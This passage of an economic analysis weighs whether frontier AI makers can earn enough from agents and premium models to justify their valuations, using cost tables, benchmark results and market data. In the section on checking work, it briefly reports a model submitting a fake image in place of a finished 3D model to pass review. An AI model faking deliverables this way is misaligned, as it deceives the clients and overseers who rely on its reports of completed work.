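| Drug research | $500 billion | 25% / 50% | $25 billion | $75 billion |
| Materials research | $150 billion | 25% / 50% | $8 billion | $23 billion |
| Law | $1,500 billion | 40% / 70% | $120 billion | $315 billion |
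| Finance | $1,500 billion | 40% / 70% | $120 billion | $315 billion |
| Total | | | about $350 billion | about $1,040 billion |

The middle total is less than half of the $733 billion that the spring valuations require on the optimistic assumptions, and a quarter of the $1.4 trillion that the December prices require. The generous total is more than $733 billion but less than $1.4 trillion. Both totals include the revenue of every model maker. If OpenAI and Anthropic win two thirds of it, they get about $230 billion in the middle case and $695 billion in the generous one, which is still slightly less than the spring valuations require.

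Other income would narrow the gap but not close it. If each company built a consulting business as large as Accenture and they collected $25 billion of royalties between them, that income and the middle case's access sales would together produce about $135 billion of cash a year at a 40% margin. This is 46% of what the spring prices require on the optimistic assumptions (own calculation).

More than two thirds of the total in the middle case comes from law and finance, where the estimate counts all the work a model could do as high-end. If most of that work needs the best model, demand extends beyond a few specialised tasks and premise 3 is wrong. If only the hardest cases need it, the total is much smaller and premise 4 looks right. Security, drug research and materials research together contribute about $110 billion in the middle case, less than a sixth of the lowest requirement for the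 spring valuations.

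## Testing whether agents extend the demand for the best models

Defenders of the valuations expect agents to create demand for the best models in law, finance and ordinary work, because agents use far more tokens than chats and depend more on the model's reliability. Higher token use alone wouldn't raise demand for the most expensive models, because customers could buy the extra tokens from a cheap supplier. The case against premise 1 therefore depends mainly on reliability.

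### What one task costs

Suppose an online shop charges some customers the wrong tax. A programmer can paste the suspect code into a chat and ask what is wrong. The answer costs just under 2 cents on Claude Opus 5.5, with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output.

An agent given the same problem starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code. It makes a plan, searches the shop's files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Suppose it repeats this loop 30 times, and each cycle adds 400 tokens from the model and 600 from its tools. The model rereads the whole record each time, so its input grows from 5,000 tokens in the first cycle to 34,000 in the last. In total it reads 585,000 tokens and writes 12,000, about 240 times as many as in the chat.

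The cost rises by less than that because sellers charge less for text the model has already processed. The table uses December 2026 list prices and assumes that reused text costs a tenth of the normal input price (own calculations).

| Model | One chat answer | Agent, 30 cycles | Agent, 60 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0005 | $0.015 | $0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.009 | $0.30 | $0.77 |
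| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.018 | $0.60 | $1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.036 | $1.19 | $3.08 |

With any of these models, the agent's 30 cycles cost 33 times as much as the chat answer. Doubling the number of cycles multiplies the cost by 2.6, because the later cycles reread a longer record. An agent that gets stuck needs more cycles, so a better model can save money by getting stuck less often. For example, Fable costs less than Opus here if it needs 30 cycles and Opus needs 60.

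But the agent on Haiku costs less than half as much as one chat answer from Fable. A customer could move all its work from Fable chats to Haiku agents, use hundreds of times as many tokens and still pay less.

### When reliability is worth paying for

In the earlier example, one uncorrected mistake ruins a 100-step task. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* therefore completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰⁰, which is 37% if *p* is 99% and 90% if *p* is 99.9%.

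This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. The next table shows how the result changes if the agent corrects some of its errors (own calculations).

| Share of mistakes repaired | Finished tasks at 99% per step | Finished tasks at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% |
| Half | 61% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

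A weaker model that repairs nine mistakes in ten does as well as a stronger one that repairs none. (The stronger model is probably better at noticing its mistakes too, so comparing the two along a single row may be unfair to it.)

An agent can also start again from the beginning. Five independent attempts by the weaker model, which succeeds 37% of the time, have a 90% chance of producing at least one good result, but a person or a program has to identify it. Suppose the weaker model has Sonnet's price and the stronger one has Fable's. If an automatic test catches every failure at no cost, a finished task costs $0.81 on the weaker model and $1.32 on the stronger, so the weaker model is cheaper. If each failure instead wastes ten minutes of an employee's time, which Rolfes prices at $17, a finished task costs about $30 on the weaker model and $3 on the stronger (own calculations).

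The best model therefore justifies its higher price where people have to catch mistakes, but much less so where software can catch them. This weakens the case that agents extend the demand for the best models, because agents have sold best in software development, where automatic tests are common.

Evidence on repeated attempts supports the case for frontier AI companies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the nonprofit runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result all six times. Most failures therefore came from tasks the agent couldn't do rather than from bad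 luck.

Retrying helps much less in that case. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, five attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%, compared with 97% if its errors were independent (own calculation). Buying more cheap attempts doesn't help with tasks the agent can't do.

### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance jobs. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects done by freelancers on Upwork. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

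The November figures below come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Model or agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% |

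In both July and November, the best model completed about twice as many projects as the next best. The projects are ordinary commissions, unlike finding flaws in an operating system, so the results are the strongest evidence here against the idea that only a few specialised uses benefit from the best model.

Part of the gap in July came from Fable 5's larger budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Its tokens cost twice as much as those of Opus 4.8, so it could use about one and a half times as many (own calculation). The agents had also improved since 2025. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, now opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back for changes until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this loop turned extra spending into better work.

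The index also gives a reason to doubt the 100-step example. If each hour of work added more chances to fail, agents would do worst on the longest jobs. They do in programming, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold across these projects. The type of work seems to matter more than the number of steps.

### Longer tasks

METR measures agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. It indicates how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs.

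METR's earlier tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security, could not give reliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives new measurements that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

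METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more certain than its estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR also cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% after finding a modelling mistake (METR, 2026). And a tenfold increase in the horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

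A 50% success rate is also too low for most paying customers. In February 2026, before it corrected the mistake, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing 14.5-hour tasks but an 80% chance only on tasks of about one hour. If the risk of error per hour were constant, the 80% figure would have been about 4.7 hours (own calculation). Reliability falls sooner than a constant risk implies, so buyers may still pay for a better success rate on many one-day tasks.

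Fast progress can also reduce demand for the most expensive models. If the length of tasks the best models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from one day to one week in a little over eight months (own calculation). If cheaper models trail the best models by eight months, they can do one-day tasks by the time the best models can do one-week tasks. In that case, agents extend the demand for the best models only if customers keep finding longer or harder jobs for them.

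### What customers do with agents

So far customers have found such jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. The share of individual users who made at least one request in a month that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated those hours from a 0.1% sample of users, and the figures count requests rather than finished jobs, but measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

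The study also shows the volume effect. In June 2026, only 17.3% of users in organisations had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but Codex produced 63.3% of the combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT (own calculation).

Software work still dominates the use of agents. In outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of output tokens among engineers, compared with 17.6% among legal staff. Inside OpenAI, Codex's share in departments such as legal and recruiting rose from close to zero in January to about 20% by early April, and then to 75% within a month. Other companies may follow the same pattern, but OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and got training and encouragement to use the product, so their use doesn't show what a customer who pays by the token would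 buy.

People who argue that customers' use keeps growing often cite a different OpenAI study. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that firms which had bought ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 were generating nearly four times as many output tokens by March 2026, or about 17% more each month (own calculation). The growth spanned work as varied as drafting, research, law and tax.

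The study is weak evidence about agents, because nearly all the growth came from ordinary ChatGPT use and not from Codex. It is also weak evidence about revenue, because it counts tokens in a product that companies buy by the seat, and longer answers to the same questions would raise the count. But it shows that companies that have AI keep finding uses for it, which both sides of the dispute could accept.

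Field studies of programmers have had mixed results on whether the extra use is worthwhile. In a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools were far weaker than current agents, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on users' impressions of how much an agent helps them.

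In newer studies, agents do more but still need supervision. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions in which users often corrected the agent and the work often differed from benchmark tasks. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that output per person rose as employees adopted agents. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Other companies will probably see smaller gains, because Anthropic is unusually well placed to use its own product.

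### Lambert's case for paying more

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues that coding agents have created the first large market in which people keep paying a substantial premium for more intelligent models. Lambert thinks people who depend on an agent for their work "will always pay more for the best" because the difference shows in how much they get done. Lambert would pay $2,000 a month for the current tools, ten times the price of Anthropic's $200 plan.

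If about 30 million people paid that much, they would bring in $733 billion a year, the least the companies would together need to justify their spring valuations (own calculation). More than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT by December 2026, but most of them probably pay $20 a month or less. Lambert also points out that "coding agent" is a misleading name for general agents that work by writing code. The market for them could therefore extend beyond programmers.

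Lambert's willingness to pay is evidence of what agents are worth to one expert who uses them heavily. Employers, who pay for most agents at work, have to decide whether the average employee gains enough to justify the price, and Lambert concedes that many companies are pushing agents onto people who gain very little. Lambert also thinks investors' money is subsidising tokens, which makes current demand look stronger than it would be if customers paid the full cost.

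The argument is more convincing when limited to varied work. In a later set of predictions, Interconnects says closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar test scores, and that this matters most when a person keeps giving the model new kinds of problem. A company that runs the same task a million times can test whether a cheap model works for it, but a consultant who asks for something different every hour can't, and may sensibly pay for the model least likely to fail on something unfamiliar. This would extend high-end demand to many professions, but not to repetitive work, however much of it agents do.

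### People still have to check the work

By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If they read it all, their agents' output could only double before reading filled the whole week (own calculation).

This limits the volume argument, because companies won't buy ever more agent work that nobody has time to approve. But it may strengthen the reliability argument, because people who can't read everything have to trust some of it, and they will trust a better model with more. Employees at Anthropic have responded by building tools that monitor their agents, which is a way to trust them without reading all their work.

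Having one AI check another works poorly on whole projects. When the Center for AI Safety tried automatic judges on the Remote Labor Index, the judges gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human judges did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of the finished object, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D file itself. So the high repair rates that make cheap models competitive in the 100-step example may be realistic for software with good tests but far too optimistic for design work.

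### More tokens and more money

Peterson cites data from Vercel's gateway, where the number of OpenAI tokens nearly doubled between June and July 2026 but their value at list prices rose by only about 15%. The average price per token therefore fell by roughly 40% (own calculation). The data cover only one gateway and one month, but they match the pattern to expect if customers add a lot of cheap work to a stable amount of expensive work.

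Agents are well suited to mixing models because the steps of a task differ in difficulty. Working out why the shop charges the wrong tax may need Fable, while running the tests and summarising the results may not. If Fable handled 5 of the 30 cycles and Haiku the other 25, the task would cost about $0.21 instead of $1.19, ignoring the cost of passing the record between them (own calculation). The customer would still need the best model, but its maker would lose over 80% of the revenue from the task.

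Giving easy steps to a cheap model is safe only if it does them reliably. Suppose a cheap model takes over the 80 easiest steps in the 100-step example. The agent still finishes 90% of tasks if the cheap model matches the best model's 99.9% reliability on those steps, but only 66% if its reliability is 99.5% (own calculation). Model routing therefore works best where someone has measured the cheap model's reliability on each kind of step, which again favours repetitive work.

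New customers also cost money to serve. Peterson notes that usage grows only as companies connect models to their own systems and reorganise work around them, and that the sellers increasingly pay for part of this. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will build such systems with customers.

### Work that is harder to check

Developers train models to code partly by letting them try problems and rewarding solutions that pass automatic tests. This is harder for work without a clear right answer, so success in coding may not carry over to it. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Models had to design new tests of AI abilities, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical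 arguments.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI and similarly found that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

The Remote Labor Index provides evidence to the contrary, because nobody can test an animation or a floor plan automatically, and Fable 5.2 still produced acceptable work in 41.3% of projects. However, freelance projects come with a written brief, and much office work does not. Together, these results suggest that agents are spreading beyond software into jobs that someone can specify clearly, but that they still can't do jobs that consist mainly of deciding what to do. Agents bring in little revenue from those jobs for now, whichever model a customer chooses.

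Ordinary tasks also differ in how much a better model helps. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) compared ten mostly 2025 models on tasks from across the American economy. The models differed most on tasks that involved advising or instructing someone, and least on record-keeping and verification. Where one model clearly came first, it was nearly always gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. This ranking is of little use here because the study left out some expensive models to save money and tested single answers, not agents. The pattern across tasks is more useful, and suggests that any premium for better models is more likely to come from advisory work than from administration.

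### Pricing an agent against a wage

Suppose an employee who costs $100 an hour needs one hour for a task. An agent attempts it first and succeeds with probability *p*. The employee spends ten minutes checking the result, at a cost of $17, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The most the employer would pay for the attempt is

*pW* − *R*

where *W* is the $100 wage cost and *R* is the $17 for checking. With a 90% success rate, that comes to $73. The tokens cost $1.19 if the task takes Fable 30 cycles, so on this simple view Anthropic could charge about sixty times its list price.

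The employer can choose other agents, so the agent with the 90% success rate has to offer at least as good a deal as the alternative in the left column of the table (own calculations).

| Employer's best alternative | Most the 90% agent can charge | What the employer saves |
|---|---|---|
| The employee does the task | $73.00 | $0 |
| A cheaper agent: 75% success, $0.30 | $15.30 | $57.70 |
| A rival agent: 89% success, $1.19 | $2.19 | $70.81 |
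| An equally good agent: 90% success, $1.19 | $1.19 | $71.81 |

The seller can base its price on the wage only when no other agent can do the job at all. Otherwise it can charge only for how much better its agent is than the next best one, at $1 for each extra percentage point of success on this task. Most of the saving then goes to the employer, but if competitors buy the same agent and cut their prices, the benefit may soon pass to customers.

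The wage also matters more than the example suggests. The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth just over $144,000, or about $600 each, and took 28.9 hours on average, so the work paid about $21 an hour. If the agent replaced an hour of that work and a $100-an-hour employee still had to spend ten minutes checking it, the employer would pay at most $2 for the attempt. For a whole $600 project, a 41.3% chance of success is worth about $248 before the cost of checking and a 21% chance about $126, so Fable 5.2's lead would be worth about $122 a project (own calculations). In July, Fable 5's 16.1% chance was worth $97, less than its $150 spending limit.

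These prices determine how much work agents would have to do to support the valuations. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to earn the whole $733 billion from one-hour tasks like the first one, at $73 each they would need about 10 billion tasks a year, equivalent to the full-time work of 6 million people. At $15.30 they would need the work of 27 million people, and at $1.19, 340 million (own calculation, at 1,800 hours a year). In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI listed their best generally available models at the same price per token, which suggests that they set prices as close competitors more than by reference to wages.

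## Testing whether cheaper models take over routine work

In August 2026, open-weight models processed most of the tokens (56%) passing through Vercel's gateway for the first time, but received only 14% of the estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). So cheaper models already do a lot of the work, consistent with premise 2. OpenAI and Anthropic lose revenue only if customers would otherwise have paid them for that work.

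### How a lead wears off

A company with the best model can charge extra until someone else sells one about as good. If the rival model is open-weight, many hosts can offer it and undercut one another. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 90 companies that had hosted models on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed models.

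Distillation helps followers catch up sooner, because training on a strong model's answers is cheaper than independently working out how to produce answers that good. The strong model's maker can ban customers who do this, but has to identify them first. Interconnects expects the leading companies to delay releasing their best models to outside developers, partly because of distillation. Delaying would protect their lead but reduce their metered sales.

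Switching is technically easy because many sellers accept requests in the same format. Customers of Vercel's gateway can change models by editing one line of code. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), which uses payment data from more than 70,000 American businesses, found that 52% of the businesses that use OpenAI or Anthropic use both.

Customers can also divide a task between models. Reading accounts for about 85% of an agent's bill in a typical session, according to figures Mane cites in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (2026). A cheap model can do most of that reading and leave the top model only the steps that need judgment. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, tested a version of this on a banking benchmark, rewriting the instructions to suit each model and, in one set-up, passing difficult situations to a larger model.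 The 7% figure excludes the developer's time, and the method works only if there is some way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

Passing work between models also costs money, because the second model has to read the record without the discount for reused text. In the earlier online shop example, an agent that used Fable for 5 of its 30 cycles and Haiku for the rest cost about $0.21. If Fable takes over once, halfway through, the extra reading adds about $0.14. The total is still 70% below the $1.19 the task costs on Fable alone (own calculation).

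### The gap in ability and the gap in price

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed models' scores. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another measurement, by a British government institute.

| Published | Ability measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
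| May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| August 2026 (British institute) | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The delay in general ability grew slightly between October and May, so distillation wasn't closing the gap over that period. The four-month delay corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

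Individual releases can look much closer. About five weeks after Fable 5 came out, Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had chosen. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

A four-month lead may be long enough for a company to charge a premium. To keep charging it for the ten years in Peterson's calculation, the company would have to renew its lead about thirty times (own calculation).

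The price gap depends on which models are compared. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. In August 2026, Tunguz compared Fable 5, which cost $20 per million tokens of mixed input and output, with the six models that handled 80% of OpenRouter's volume. Those six cost an average of $0.50, a fortieth as much, and achieved on average about 77% of the best available score.

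The best open-weight models offer smaller savings. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek in July. DeepSeek's cheapest model cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price, so K3 and GLM 5.2 must have cost at least two thirds of that average. Anthropic's tokens cost 2.2 times the average, which is at most about three times the price of K3 or GLM 5.2 (own calculation).

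### What the 95% forecast would mean for revenue

Suppose the unnamed investor who spoke to Axios is right, and open models end up with 95% of companies' queries. If, out of 100 queries, the 95 that go to open models cost $1 each and the other five cost $50 each, those five account for $250 of the $345 spent, or 72%. If the five cost $5 each, they account for $25 of $120, or 21%. When each of the five costs *k* times as much as an open-model query, their share of spending is 5*k* / (95 + 5*k*).

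The table applies this to the price gaps above, assuming that all queries are equally long (own calculations).

| Price gap | *k* | Spending on the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The largest saving mentioned to Axios | 50 | 72% |
| Fable 5 and OpenRouter's six most-used models, August | 40 | 68% |
| Average closed and open-weight tokens on Vercel, August | 7.8 | 29% |
| Illustration | 5 | 21% |
| Anthropic's average and the best open-weight models, July | about 3 | 14% |

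A small share of queries can bring in most of the revenue, but only while they cost much more than the rest. If the share is 5%, each of those queries must cost more than 19 times as much as an ordinary one for them to bring in more than half the revenue.

A smaller price gap isn't always bad for the frontier companies. If they cut the price of a hard query from $50 to $5, their revenue falls from $250 to $25, and they need ten times as many queries to make up for it. If customers instead replace their $1 models with better open ones at $10, the frontier companies still collect $250, even though the gap also shrinks to fivefold and their share of spending to 21%.

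Hard queries can also be longer. A 30-cycle agent task costs 33 times as much as a chat answer from the same model. If the hard 5% of queries were agent tasks and the rest were chats, frontier tokens would need to cost only one and a half times as much as other tokens to take 72% of spending (own calculation). But open-weight models are starting to compete for those long tasks. Vercel found that K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, and by the end of July it used as many per request as Opus 4.8.

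### Volume and spending on the marketplaces

Vercel's monthly figures show that open-weight models gained volume for months before they gained much money.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Sales can grow even as their share of spending falls. Total spending on the gateway rose 37% in July, so spending on everything except these open-weight models grew by about 30%. Spending on Anthropic's models rose by roughly 46% (own calculations), helped by the return of Fable 5 after its suspension. In August, spending outside the open-weight models grew if the total rose by more than about 6% (own calculation).

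OpenAI's average price per token on the gateway fell about 40% in July because 85% of the added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. This shows that a company can keep a customer and still earn much less from each token. Anthropic had no equivalent model in July, and Vercel concluded that Anthropic's customers could cut costs only by leaving. Haiku 5.5, which costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, has since given them a reason to stay, though Anthropic earns very little on each Haiku token.

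The average price per token across the whole gateway fell 13.6% in July. It fell another 23.2% in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Vercel attributes all of July's fall to customers' choice of models, since the average would have been about flat with June's mix. A quarter of the larger teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, but another quarter paid at least 20% more per token.

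OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* look worse for the frontier companies, but they measure tokens rather than revenue. In early December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, while Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth with less than a sixth of that. On Vercel in July, an average Anthropic token cost about 35 times as much as one from DeepSeek's V4 Flash. At that ratio, 2.2 trillion Claude tokens would bring in as much money as all 77.8 trillion DeepSeek tokens (own calculation).

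Spending on OpenRouter has grown quickly but may now be stalling. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, paid token use rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% but spending didn't grow.

### What the marketplaces miss

Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market for running models. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through a large cloud provider, don't appear in OpenRouter's figures, and they are probably less inclined to shop around. Vercel also values every request at list price, which ignores negotiated discounts.

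The marketplaces also miss a lot of open-weight use. Fireworks, which hosts such models, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day (Constellation Research, *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*). That is over three times what OpenRouter's top model handles in a week (own calculation). Nathan Lambert, who tracks this data closely, calls all the measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" (*How big is the open model economy today?*, 2026).

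Payment records are a better guide because they include direct purchases. In Ramp's data, cited by Tunguz, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of spending on its models a month after launch. On Vercel in July, Fable 5 accounted for about 20% of spending on Anthropic's models (own calculation), and Opus 4.8 for more. This supports the earlier guess that Anthropic earned most of its money from models other than its most expensive one.

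### Demirer and colleagues' study of demand

The most careful study of this market uses older data. Demirer and colleagues collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter up to December 2025, and Microsoft gave them records of companies' use of its Azure cloud service from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one has a post at Amazon. Both companies sell access to models.

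The question was how much more people buy when the price falls. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of −1, a small price cut leaves total spending unchanged. Spending rises if demand responds more strongly and falls if it responds less.

Better models tend to cost more and sell more, which would distort a simple comparison of prices and sales. The study therefore compares hosts that sell the same open-weight model at different prices, adjusting for speed and for how much text each host accepts.

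| What the comparison holds fixed | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 |
| The model on each day, and each host's usual sales of it | −1.11 |

At a price elasticity of −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue (own calculation). The margin of error is large enough that its revenue could instead fall. Some of the extra sales come from other hosts, so a market-wide price cut would add fewer sales. The paper concludes that lower prices probably reduce total spending in the short run, though over several years companies may find many new uses for cheap tokens.

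The study could estimate elasticities only for open-weight models, since closed ones cost nearly the same at every host, so that result doesn't measure how many Claude customers would leave if Kimi became cheaper. When a user doesn't choose a host, OpenRouter's software picks one, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software. EconoTimes gives much higher elasticities for OpenRouter in 2026, at 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.2 in the fourth. Those figures are not directly comparable with the study's, because use also grew for reasons other than price, such as better models.

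The study's data on new releases bears more directly on whether cheaper models take over routine work. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models barely changed. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seemed to add new use without much reducing use of other models. Other events could have affected these before-and-after comparisons, but they suggest that in early 2025 people used cheap models mostly for new work.

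Prices also varied a lot by subject. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation, but only $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The low price for legal work weakens the case for the valuations, because law made up about a third of the middle estimate of high-end revenue above. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and law firms may pay far more.

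Some of the findings are now out of date. The average price per token held steady in 2025 because customers responded to falling prices by buying better models, but on OpenRouter it fell 83% in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Open-weight models had about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, despite being much cheaper. whoisnnamdi notes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that OpenRouter had called a share of around 30% an "equilibrium". By mid-2026, Tunguz put the share at 69% of the tokens on named models. Customers may have needed better open models, or just more time, before switching to save money.

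### Companies that switched

Tunguz collects several examples of companies moving to cheaper models. Lindy, which makes AI assistants, said it had moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4 and would save millions of dollars. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, said that sending some requests to cheaper models had in some cases kept its costs roughly flat while its token use grew exponentially. Lindy's decision means lost revenue for a frontier company, while Coinbase's may only mean that revenue stops growing.

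Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, gave Kimi K2.6 extra training and tested it on 100 legal tasks. The model fully passed 15 for a total of $84, while Claude Opus fully passed 14 for $954. The one-task difference is meaningless, but Kimi cost $5.60 per passed task and Opus cost $68 (own calculation). Since both models failed at least 85% of the tasks, Harvey's customers might still pay for a better model if one existed.

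Cursor, which may have been one of Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025, built its own coding model, Composer, on top of Kimi K2.5. Cursor's users may still use Anthropic's models for harder work.

Large companies have also limited their spending. According to Activant Capital, an investment firm, Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding by April and then capped each engineer's spending at $1,500 a month per tool. Microsoft cancelled most of its internal Claude Code licences and moved thousands of employees to its own GitHub Copilot.

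These examples show that switching is possible but not how common it is. Companies rarely announce that they have kept the same supplier, and investors can profit when people believe their claims. Tunguz says that his portfolio companies increasingly default to smaller and open models, and those companies become more attractive businesses if models are cheap. Vercel and OpenRouter also benefit when customers use several suppliers.

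### Why customers may keep paying

When a large company switches models, changing the line of code is a small part of the work. The company may also have to rewrite instructions that suited the old model, test the results and get approval from its security and legal departments. In Microsoft's records, more than half of companies used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several put over 90% of their use on one. But this inertia benefits whichever supplier a company already has. Interconnects expects many businesses to find an open model that is good enough for a task and keep using it, because setting up a replacement is expensive.

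Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* predicts that spending will follow usage, but concedes that many American and European buyers refuse to use Chinese models. American hosts can run these models and keep customers' data out of China, but buyers may still worry about how the developer trained them. American models now carry political risk too. After a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June, some European buyers began to ask whether they could safely depend on American suppliers.

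Running an open-weight model can also cost more than its token price suggests. A company that rents its own machines pays for them even when they are idle. If an open model costs a tenth as much as a closed one on fully used machines, the saving disappears when the machines are busy only 10% of the time (own calculation). Kimi K3 is the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters, so few companies could run it themselves. Most companies can avoid paying for idle machines by buying from a host that shares machines among many customers. Constellation Research expects hosted use to spread faster than self-hosting.

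Better models can also keep creating work that cheaper ones can't yet do. When Fable 5 returned to Vercel in July, its daily volume was almost exactly what it had been before the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. It quickly reached 13.2% of spending on Vercel's gateway. Tunguz expects each new frontier model to win less business than the one before, because existing models are already good enough for more tasks. So far, the evidence on coding is better for the frontier companies. In July DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel, yet Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money. Gradient Flow doesn't expect the gap in coding agents to close soon.

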